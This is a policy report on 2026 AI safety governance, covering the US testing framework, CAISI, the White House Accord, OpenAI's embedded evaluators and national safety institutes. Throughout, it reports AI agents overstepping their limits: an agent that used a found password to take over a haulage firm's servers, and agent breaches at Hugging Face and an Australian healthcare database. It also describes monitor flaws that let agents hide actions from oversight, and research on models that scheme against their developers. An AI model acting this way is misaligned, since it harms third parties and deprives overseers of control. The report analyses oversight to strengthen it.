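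Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details of the White House's AI framework before a briefing on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor also reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. If so, it may have changed who in government runs the testing more than the testing itself.

Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, observed that the framework arrived weeks after rogue agents had breached companies. Trump had set its subject and deadline on 2 June, before the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which suggests that the framework did not begin as a response to the breaches. Officials could have added something about misbehaving agents in the final weeks, but nobody outside the briefings can check whether they did.

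It is particularly unclear how the framework applies to open models, whose developers publish the weights. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported on 9 September that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. That doesn't establish that the framework excludes open models, and the order itself makes no exception for them. But the order's procedure fits them badly, because it assumes that a developer will give a model to a few trusted partners before everyone else. An open release reaches everyone at once and can't be undone, so testing beforehand matters more for open models than for any other kind.

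A developer that missed the briefing also has to decide whether to opt in to rules it hasn't read. Large companies know what the government expects and can plan their launches around it. This is the advantage for incumbents that Stan's title refers to. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, as did the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, in a letter.

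The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, and there appears to have been no announcement of its publication since. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* pointed out that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or disclose that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra only because its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned it, calling the process "productive".

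Some of this secrecy makes sense, because developers could train their models on published test problems, and the scores would then mean little. Detailed results might also show attackers which model to use for which task. But the order classifies only the benchmarking process. The White House could publish the usual length of a review, the conditions for taking part and the steps that follow a bad result without revealing the test problems.

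### Cyber capability and misbehaviour

The order covers how well a model can break into a computer, but not whether it would do so uninstructed. A model needs some skill to break into a well-defended system on its own initiative, so a cyber test can identify the models whose misbehaviour would be most damaging, but not which of them are likely to misbehave. Some break-ins also take little skill. The agent that borrowed the haulage firm's servers only had to read a password in a configuration file and log in, which a model far below the NSA's threshold could do.

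Testers measuring an agent's hacking skill might also notice it going where it shouldn't, depending on how they score the test. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. If testers check only that the booking exists, the agent passes even if it made a huge mistake on the way. Similarly, an agent that reached its target through a stranger's server would get full marks on a cyber benchmark that records only whether the target was reached. Because the government's benchmarks are classified, outsiders can't tell whether its testers also read the steps the agent took.

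Neither the published details of the testing agreements nor the text of the order provides much for the time after a model misbehaves.

| | CAISI's testing agreements | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who looks for misbehaviour | CAISI and other agencies, in models that developers supply; the published aims concern capabilities and security | The government, for cyber capability only, in models that developers choose to submit |
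| Whom the developer must tell, and how soon | No published duty to report incidents | No duty to report incidents |
| Who can stop the model | The developer; no published power for CAISI | The developer; the order creates no licence or preclearance |
| Who checks the repair | CAISI could, if the developer supplies the repaired model | No provision |

The unpublished agreements and framework could contain further terms. The Fable and Mythos episode shows that the US government can stop a model by other means, and Lutnick's statement that Anthropic had addressed the concerns implies that someone checked the fix. But the government was worried about misuse through a jailbreak, and it responded by cutting off customers' access. That would not have affected the overnight agent, which was running inside the company and had no customers.

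The order's section on crime doesn't fill this gap. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting "anyone who utilizes AI" to get into a computer illegally, which fits a criminal who sends an agent to steal data. But the developer of the overnight agent had only asked for faster software, and because computer-crime law generally depends on intent, a prosecutor would probably struggle to bring a case. The Accord comes closer to addressing the problem. Its signatories promised controls to keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

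### CAISI's leadership and independence

CAISI had two directors in 2026 and lost both by the end of July. The first, Collin Burns, lasted less than a week in April. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration. A strict rule against hiring people who have worked for AI developers would leave few candidates, because a large share of the people who understand frontier models well have done so, although it is reasonable to worry about a director testing his former employer's models.

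Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. The administration gave no reason, but Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that a Commerce Department official described the appointment as interim from the start. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head while also running NIST, and CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

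CAISI has also been absent from some important decisions. In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities, and named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) called the institute "a bit player" in the current debates about AI. CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase it.

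CAISI then stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. It had previously released technical assessments of Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had suddenly stopped. The Associated Press reported the halt in November but gave no official explanation for it. CAISI may still be testing as many models as before and sharing its findings with developers, but outside researchers can no longer check its methods, and customers can't learn what it found.

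The White House has meanwhile become more involved with CAISI. In October The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials from the Commerce Department to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays that report, says they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI.

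Critics fear that political staff will alter or withhold the institute's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, argues that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter, to be decided in secret at the executive branch's discretion. He thinks the government should publicly explain decisions that have such large consequences for the public.

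Supporters of the change reply that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the government makes decisions on AI.

The argument about influence has some force, because CAISI seems to have had little at the Commerce Department. It was absent from Gold Eagle, and the text of the June order does not mention it. If the White House is going to decide which models companies can release, its staff should at least hear from the people who have tested them. More money is so far only a hope, since none of these accounts mentions a budget increase.

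There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISI finding. CAISI stopped publishing before the reported move, so the move can't have caused the halt. The two together are still worse than either alone. If CAISI reported to the White House but still published its results, outsiders might notice when a result looked wrong or a well-known model was missing. Without publication, they have to trust the White House, which also wants American companies to win the AI race.

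Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has proposed a law that would make CAISI a permanent unit of NIST. This would make it harder for a president to move or close the center, but it wouldn't give CAISI access to any model unless Congress added that power.

CAISI's purpose has also become less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the largest companies are also setting up internal evaluation teams and hiring outside evaluators. CAISI can offer classified knowledge about weapons and other national security risks that a private evaluator usually lacks. But misbehaviour often starts inside the company, long before a release, so an evaluator working there may well see more of it than CAISI does, as long as the company continues to allow access.

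## The White House Accord and outside evaluators inside companies

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which gave outside evaluators a formal place in American AI policy. The companies promised to control their own models, let outsiders assess those controls and report problems to their boards. OpenAI has since agreed to let four outside organisations work inside the company, though on narrower terms than its chief executive had promised.

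According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign. The signing companies therefore differ from CAISI's announced testing partners, which include Microsoft but not Meta.

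### The Accord clause by clause

The accord is one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main clauses, starting with the principle that every company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The signers then agree to four "layers of controls and audits".

Each company promises robust internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The clause lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch, and says the controls are to "ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

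The pledges of 2023 and 2024 and the British memoranda don't address misbehaviour this directly. The clause also covers more than hacking. The overnight agent that borrowed a haulage firm's servers accessed a technical system in a way nobody intended, even though it didn't break through any defences. The clause covers training too, so a company can't exclude a model just because the model is unreleased.

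It is still hard to hold a company to the promise. "Unintended" could refer to the intentions of the system's developer, user or owner, and these can conflict. The signers also did not define "robust", so if an agent broke into a stranger's computer, the company could reply that its controls were robust but had failed on this occasion.

Each company also promises to empower an internal team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that any problems get fixed. The clause doesn't require the team to be separate from the engineers who built the controls, or give the team authority to overrule a product manager who wants to launch.

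Next, each company is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the controls are operating as intended. Either would satisfy the clause, so companies have some latitude. An auditor usually checks a company's practices against a standard, while an evaluator might spend months trying to make a model misbehave.

The outside evaluator is also asked a narrow question. If the developer of the overnight agent had a monitor that screened only customers' requests, the monitor would have been working as intended while the agent used the haulage firm's servers. A good evaluator would point out that the monitor did not check the agent's own actions, but a cautious one could answer the question as written and give the company a clean report.

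Finally, each company is to designate an independent committee of its board to oversee the people running the controls, receive reports from the internal and external reviewers, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. This could help a safety team whose warnings a busy executive would otherwise ignore. The benefit depends on how independent the directors are, and the signers set no test for that.

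The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves.

### What the Accord leaves out

The Accord has no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. It also doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore both report that their controls had passed an outside assessment, even if one assessor had read some documents and the other had spent weeks attacking the controls.

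The Accord also doesn't require a company to report incidents to anyone outside it, including CAISI and the public. This matters most in the haulage firm's case. The internal team might well spot the agent, and the Accord's preamble calls for companies to identify and resolve issues "promptly". But the company could do both without telling the firm, which would go on using a password that the agent had already exploited.

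The Accord is stronger than the agreements with AISI and CAISI on who looks for misbehaviour, because it assigns three groups to look for it and covers models that the company never releases. The company must report misbehaviour only to its own directors, and has no deadline for doing so. The company can stop the model, and a board committee with the duty to ensure a remedy could presumably insist on that, but the Accord gives no official the power to do so. The internal team and the committee must ensure that the company makes repairs. An external evaluator might test a repair, but only if the company includes the repair in the assessment.

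### The dates set on 3 December

Members of the administration's AI task force met representatives of the signatories on 3 December 2026 and set dates for some of these promises. CNA quotes parts of the White House's statement. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes one sentence more fully in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

| Date | What the companies are to do | The White House's verb |
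|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor models' alignment | "agreed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls | "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord | "will aim" |

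The board review is only an aim, so a company whose committee first meets in March will not have broken a promise. The other three are firmer commitments, but nobody can enforce them.

In the September Accord, the companies promised to implement controls that keep their models out of other people's systems, but by the end of December they only have to announce a plan for implementing them. The companies already have some controls, and a good plan would include dates for the rest, but the White House hasn't set a deadline for the controls to work.

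The wording has also changed from the Accord's. The controls are now to stop models from accessing systems in "unexpected" ways, rather than "unintended" ones. A developer can expect behavior it doesn't intend, particularly after its agents have already broken into another company. The companies are also to "hire" the auditor, which suggests that they will pay. The Accord called for an independent auditor or evaluator but didn't address payment.

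An outside auditor who starts on 31 December has a month before the board committees are due to meet, which is probably too little time to learn how a large company trains and monitors its models. The first reviews will therefore have to rely mostly on what the internal teams tell the directors.

### Evaluators with a desk inside the company

An outside tester usually receives a finished or nearly finished model and sends it tasks. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to such things as training records, monitoring logs and the engineers who can explain them. The embedded evaluator can therefore study a model that is still in training, or one that only the company's staff use.

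OpenAI tried the arrangement on a small scale between 21 July and 11 August 2026, when METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the premises.

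They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have exploited to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. A tester sending tasks to the finished product would have struggled to find flaws like these, because customers don't see the monitoring system.

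OpenAI received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and to let OpenAI redact sensitive information, which they couldn't independently disclose. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability the pilot found that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

Time was a problem in a separate investigation after the intrusion at Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

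### From a September pledge to four agreements

In September, Amodei called for slower development of advanced AI, and Anthropic pledged to bring in independent embedded evaluators with access similar to its employees'. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". METR wrote in October that evaluators would ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions normally has, including training code and the company's simulation tools.

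*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 22 September OpenAI published its own four areas and seven principles for outside assessors to work to. One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before the findings are published. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw, since announcing the flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. It is harder to justify for a finding that a model deceives its overseers, unless the details would also help someone misuse the model.

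OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo studies whether models scheme against their developers, Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

| | What it examines | What it may see | What it may publish |
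|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine oversight, and whether anyone would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports, after possible redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Subject to OpenAI's protocol on publication and disclosure |
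| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | One report, after possible redactions, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, without further detail | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

**Apollo Research** will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says it will look for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of their successors. It will ask whether training rewards such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they occur when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the reasoning behind them would be detectable.

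UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, adds that Apollo can query intermediate versions of models and read the results of training runs, including the rewards and any available reasoning. OpenAI may withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

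Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers will at least know where the gaps are, so this is better than the summer arrangement, in which METR and Redwood couldn't disclose redactions by themselves.

**METR.** Reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, is a likely place for a model to learn to cheat. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within the run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the search is narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. The two have preliminarily agreed on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but haven't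 settled its scope.

The nonprofit Transluce set out its terms in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff have access to at least one internal-only model and to raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

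Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce and OpenAI plan a longer assessment in early 2027, which would cover how test results influence decisions to release a model.

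The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction here. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in a model that only employees use, the committee would learn of it but the public wouldn't. Reporting to the committee may be the right way to handle a finding that needs quick action, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the committee acted.

**Goodfire**'s researchers will use the company's own software to monitor training runs and debug undesired behaviour. The results are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so the work is closer to technical help than to an audit. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, likens it to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

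### Pledge and terms compared

The four agreements give assessors less than the employee-like access Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before having a substantive conversation.

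That last rule could stop the most useful tips. An engineer who thinks colleagues are ignoring a warning sign has good reason to keep the conversation from the company. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Thezvi suggests that the dismissals, justified or not, may make other staff more cautious. All three regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

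OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and they have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. CNA noted that companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. An evaluator who works at several developers in turn would learn much that each wants to keep from the others. This is a stronger reason to restrict what evaluators take away, as OpenAI does by using its own devices, than to restrict whom they speak to inside the company.

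EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo considered its access too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that is right, Apollo may be unable to answer the questions about testing and internal use that it announced in November.

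Thezvi finds it plausible that the agreements nonetheless satisfy the Accord, which never mentions employee-like access. METR's second assessment comes closest to addressing the Accord's question of whether a company's monitoring works as intended, but the two sides had yet to agree on its scope. Thezvi also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

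Less is public about the other signatories. Anthropic has said it will set up an embedded programme. It has also let METR study how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but declined to give Liam Byrne's committee the full report. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI appear to have made no comparable announcement by early December, less than a month before the deadline for hiring an auditor.

### The case for self-policing

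Zuckerberg called the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. In a post that The Western Journal reproduces, he argued that people can trust the labs' technology more now that every major American lab has promised controls and several layers of audit. Trump described the Accord as "almost like a constitution". He opposes slowing development because he thinks the United States can't let China take the lead.

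Together, these amount to an argument that companies can make AI safer without waiting for Congress or losing ground to China. The argument has some merit. Nine weeks after making their promises, the signatories set dates for them, and few legislatures could have moved that quickly. A company's engineers also know where its controls are weak and can change a monitor in an afternoon, whereas a regulation specifying the monitor's design might be out of date before it took effect.

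A company is most tempted to ignore a problem when it would delay an important model, and self-policing relies on the company's honesty at that point. External evaluators are supposed to help with this, but OpenAI chose its own evaluators and the scope of their work, and it can screen individual researchers and decide which employees they meet. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give the company the final say on so much, or let it set different terms for each assessor.

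Payment adds to the problem, since an evaluator who depends on a developer's fees may soften a report to win another contract. Refusing money, as Transluce has done, doesn't solve it, because a company that dislikes an unpaid evaluator's report can still refuse to have that evaluator back, and the evaluator has no other way to see the company's training logs.

Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, so the practice isn't disqualifying in itself. But the law requires listed companies to have an audit, and in the United States a regulator inspects the auditors. Banks and investors also know roughly what a clean audit means, because auditors follow common standards. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard for evaluators' operating conditions, and Transluce will use it to document its terms. That will make assessments easier to compare, but it won't require developers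 to grant better terms.

OpenAI itself doesn't treat voluntary commitments as enough. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, writes that the company wants mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. He also announced its support for California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. A company may favour rules partly because they bind its rivals, but that is also a sound reason for having them, because under the Accord a developer that spends heavily on outside scrutiny competes with others that can do the minimum.

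### When rivals set standards together

The signatories' promise to meet and agree on safety standards raises an antitrust question, because several of them compete for the same customers. American law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Joint standards aren't automatically illegal, and courts generally weigh their benefits against the harm to competition. A shared method for testing whether agents stay within their permissions would probably be easy to defend, because customers would benefit and each company would remain free to build and price its models as it likes.

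The antitrust risk grows once a standard affects what companies sell and when they sell it. If the six companies agreed not to release a model until an outside evaluator had cleared it, they would be agreeing to delay products. If they agreed to slow development, as Amodei proposed in September with support from Altman and Musk, a plaintiff could describe it as rivals jointly restricting supply. The companies would answer that they were preventing serious harm, but courts have often been reluctant to accept safety as a reason for competitors to limit competition among themselves.

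Smaller developers might object for a different reason. Six large companies can afford internal teams, auditors and board committees, and big customers could start requiring their suppliers to meet a standard built around these. A start-up would then have to pay to meet a standard it had no part in writing.

The president's signature doesn't settle the antitrust questions, because an exemption would ordinarily have to come from Congress, and customers or competitors can sue even if the current administration approves of the meetings. The safest course for the companies' lawyers is to keep the shared standards general and let each company decide how to apply them.

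## How national AI safety institutes compare

In most countries, a company can decline to show a model to the government's AI safety institute, though it can't dismiss the institute as it can the evaluators it invites in under the Accord. Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, Australia, India, France and China each have a body, or a network of bodies, that studies the safety of advanced AI. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia have signed memoranda with American developers. These mostly commit the two sides to exchanging methods and views, and none, as published or summarised, commits the developer to giving the institute a frontier model before release.

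The table's last column lists, in order, who looks for misbehaviour, whom the developer must tell, who can stop the model and who checks the repair. A dash means the point is open, not that the answer is "no one".

| Body | Legal status | Budget and staff | Agreements with developers | Models before release | Publishes results | Looks / is told / can stop / checks repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
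| United Kingdom: AISI | Research body inside government, no regulatory power | About $80 million a year; roughly 100 staff | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft | Yes, if the developer agrees | Some; much stays private | AISI, in models it receives / no duty / developer / AISI, if it receives the new version |
| United States: CAISI | Unit of NIST | $10 million a year; staff — | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Yes, if the developer agrees | Stopped in 2026 | CAISI and other agencies, in models they receive / no published duty / developer, though the government has restricted access to models / CAISI, if it receives the new version |
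| European Union: AI Office | Part of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act | — | A code of practice that developers can sign | — | — | AI Office / AI Office, for serious incidents / Commission / Commission |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | The government's central institution for AI safety | — | Anthropic, OpenAI | Not in the published summaries | Jointly with Singapore, 2025 | Nothing published on any of the four |
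| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Public institute with a basis in the AI Basic Act | — | OpenAI; Anthropic, through the science ministry | Not in the published accounts | Yes | Joint tests of agents / nothing published on the other three |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | University research centre working for the government | — | Anthropic and Microsoft, through government bodies | No priority access from Anthropic | Jointly with Japan, 2025 | Joint testing / governments, when Anthropic judges it responsible / — / — |
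| Canada: Canadian AI Safety Institute | Run from the federal industry department | — | — | — | — | — |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Part of the federal industry department | — | Anthropic | Not in the memorandum | — | Technical exchanges / no duty / no provision / no provision |
| India: AI Safety Institute | Network of research institutions under a government programme | — | — | — | — | — |
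| France: INESIA | Network of existing state bodies | — | — | — | — | — |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association | Association of research institutions | — | Chinese developers have made joint commitments | — | — | — |

### Money and staff

The annual budget of the American institute, CAISI, is about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, AISI, according to the Associated Press. According to a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, AISI has £360 million of government money (about $480 million) and CAISI will receive about $10 million "this year". These two figures can't be compared directly because the British one is a total with no stated period. At the AP's ratio, AISI would receive about $80 million a year, and the £360 million would last about six years.

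Even eight to one may overstate the difference in effort, because staff from other agencies help with CAISI's tests and those agencies presumably pay them. AISI also works with Britain's security agencies, so it is hard to say how much outside help changes the ratio.

AISI's funding pays for people from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. According to The Indian Express, AISI's researchers don't receive information about how developers train their models, though OpenAI has started to show this information to a few private evaluators.

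AISI also runs a research fund with money from companies it tests. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund, the Alignment Project, at more than £27 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The fund supports about 60 projects on making AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI's contribution is small beside AISI's own budget and pays for research grants rather than model tests, so it probably gives OpenAI little influence over the testers. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, had a more direct conflict of interest as an early investor in Anthropic, and sold his stake after joining.

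### Japan and South Korea

The Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) said in a presentation that the government's innovation strategy for 2024 had designated it Japan's central institution for AI safety.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's agreements with developers are modest. The institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) summarises a memorandum it signed with Anthropic on 29 October 2025. The two agreed to exchange information and best practices on how companies can evaluate their models' capabilities, limitations and risks. The institute would therefore learn how Anthropic tests Claude, which is useful to a young organisation, but it wouldn't necessarily run its own tests on the model.

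The memorandum with OpenAI seems even looser. Its aim is to "explore opportunities for cooperation" on evaluation, benchmarks and cybersecurity, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026). Neither summary mentions access to models, or what OpenAI or Anthropic would do if one of their models misbehaved in Japan.

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024, and the country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, now provides for it. Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* reported that the first director, Kim Myung-joo, promised to help Korean AI companies reduce the risks that hold back their competitiveness abroad. This mission, which has no counterpart at AISI, gives the Korean institute good reason to spend time on Korean products as well as American frontier models.

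In June 2026 the institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI. The Korean technology site DigitalToday reported that the two would share testing methods for high-risk fields and develop evaluations suited to Korean language and society. They left the specific tasks and schedule for later talks.

The science ministry's memorandum with Anthropic, signed the same month, deals more directly with misbehaviour. It provides for red-team evaluations of autonomous agents, in which testers try to make the agents fail. DigitalToday reported that the Korean institute would work with Anthropic on these. Red-teaming might well have exposed the overnight agent's tendency to use any password it found. But the published accounts don't say whether Anthropic will supply agents before release or tell the institute about incidents elsewhere.

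South Korea seems willing to publish its evaluation results. Money Today (2026), a Korean business newspaper, described the country as a leader in publicising them. An institute that tests models already on sale has less to keep secret, because anyone can repeat its tests.

### Singapore

Singapore's digital ministry signed its memorandum with Anthropic on 14 October 2026. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, said the agreement covered testing and evaluation but did not give Singapore priority access to frontier models before their commercial release, The Business Times reported in *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*.

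Sellitto also said that Anthropic was committed to telling governments about incidents of concern "as quickly as we responsibly can". CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026) reports that the memorandum covers incident response and that Singapore's minister wanted full transparency immediately. Anthropic's standard differs from the minister's because it lets the company decide what is responsible. The company could delay briefly to close a security hole, or for longer to finish an internal review. A victim such as the haulage firm needs to be told before either is finished.

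In June, Singapore's media and technology regulator signed a memorandum with Microsoft on access to frontier models. TechNode Global reported that the two would write a white paper on how governments and infrastructure operators could get access for purposes such as safety testing. The paper will consider what governments need and what developers would have to work out before agreeing. It won't itself grant access, but smaller countries could use any standard terms it sets out when they negotiate with developers.

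Singapore also has a financial interest in Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models* reports that GIC, the country's sovereign wealth fund, led a $30 billion funding round for the company in February 2026. Nothing suggests that this investment has influenced any test, but it is a good reason for Singapore to publish results on Anthropic's models, including unflattering ones.

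Anthropic opened offices in Tokyo, Seoul and Singapore, each in the same week that it signed a memorandum with that country's government. The company wanted customers and official goodwill, and the governments wanted investment and expertise. That may be why the memorandums focus on partnership and include little about what happens when something goes wrong.

### Australia and Canada

The Australian Government's memorandum with Anthropic, signed on 1 April 2026, provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with Australia's AI Safety Institute. It doesn't oblige Anthropic to supply a model or report an incident.

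Anthropic described the agreement in stronger terms. In GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026), the company says it will share findings on new capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety evaluations. This is compatible with the memorandum, which allows separate arrangements on particular subjects. But if Anthropic didn't take part in an evaluation, it wouldn't be breaking any clause of the memorandum.

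The institute has its own technical specialists and works with the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, and CSIRO, the national science agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. *'Deceiving' AI tech to be expanded in Australia*, by Dudley-Nicholson and Garbutt-Young, reported from a forum in Sydney that Australian agencies have begun testing powerful models. Australia also has a particular reason to want an incident clause, because an OpenAI agent breached an Australian healthcare database in June 2026 and the public heard about it from the prime minister in September.

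The United States Studies Centre, a think tank in Sydney, has proposed a tougher approach. Australia would negotiate memoranda in which American developers commit to terms of access, and would make new data centres conditional on access to the models. The idea is plausible because Australia has land and energy that developers need. However, the think tank wants "inference access" in return, which means the ability to run a model. An Australian bank could use a model every day without anyone examining how the model behaves when it detects no monitoring.

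Canada's institute is close to the government. Its executive director is also a senior official in the industry department, as the signature block of Canada's memorandum with Australia shows. Canada got access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model in June 2026, but through its cyber security centre. The access was part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting trusted organisations search their own systems for flaws, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026).

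Australian agencies joined the same programme that month, according to Libatique's *Australia gets AI tool too dangerous for public release*. South Korea had been seeking access since at least May, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC*. Access seems to have followed alliances. Cyber Daily, citing the Financial Times, listed the eligible countries as members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States), NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

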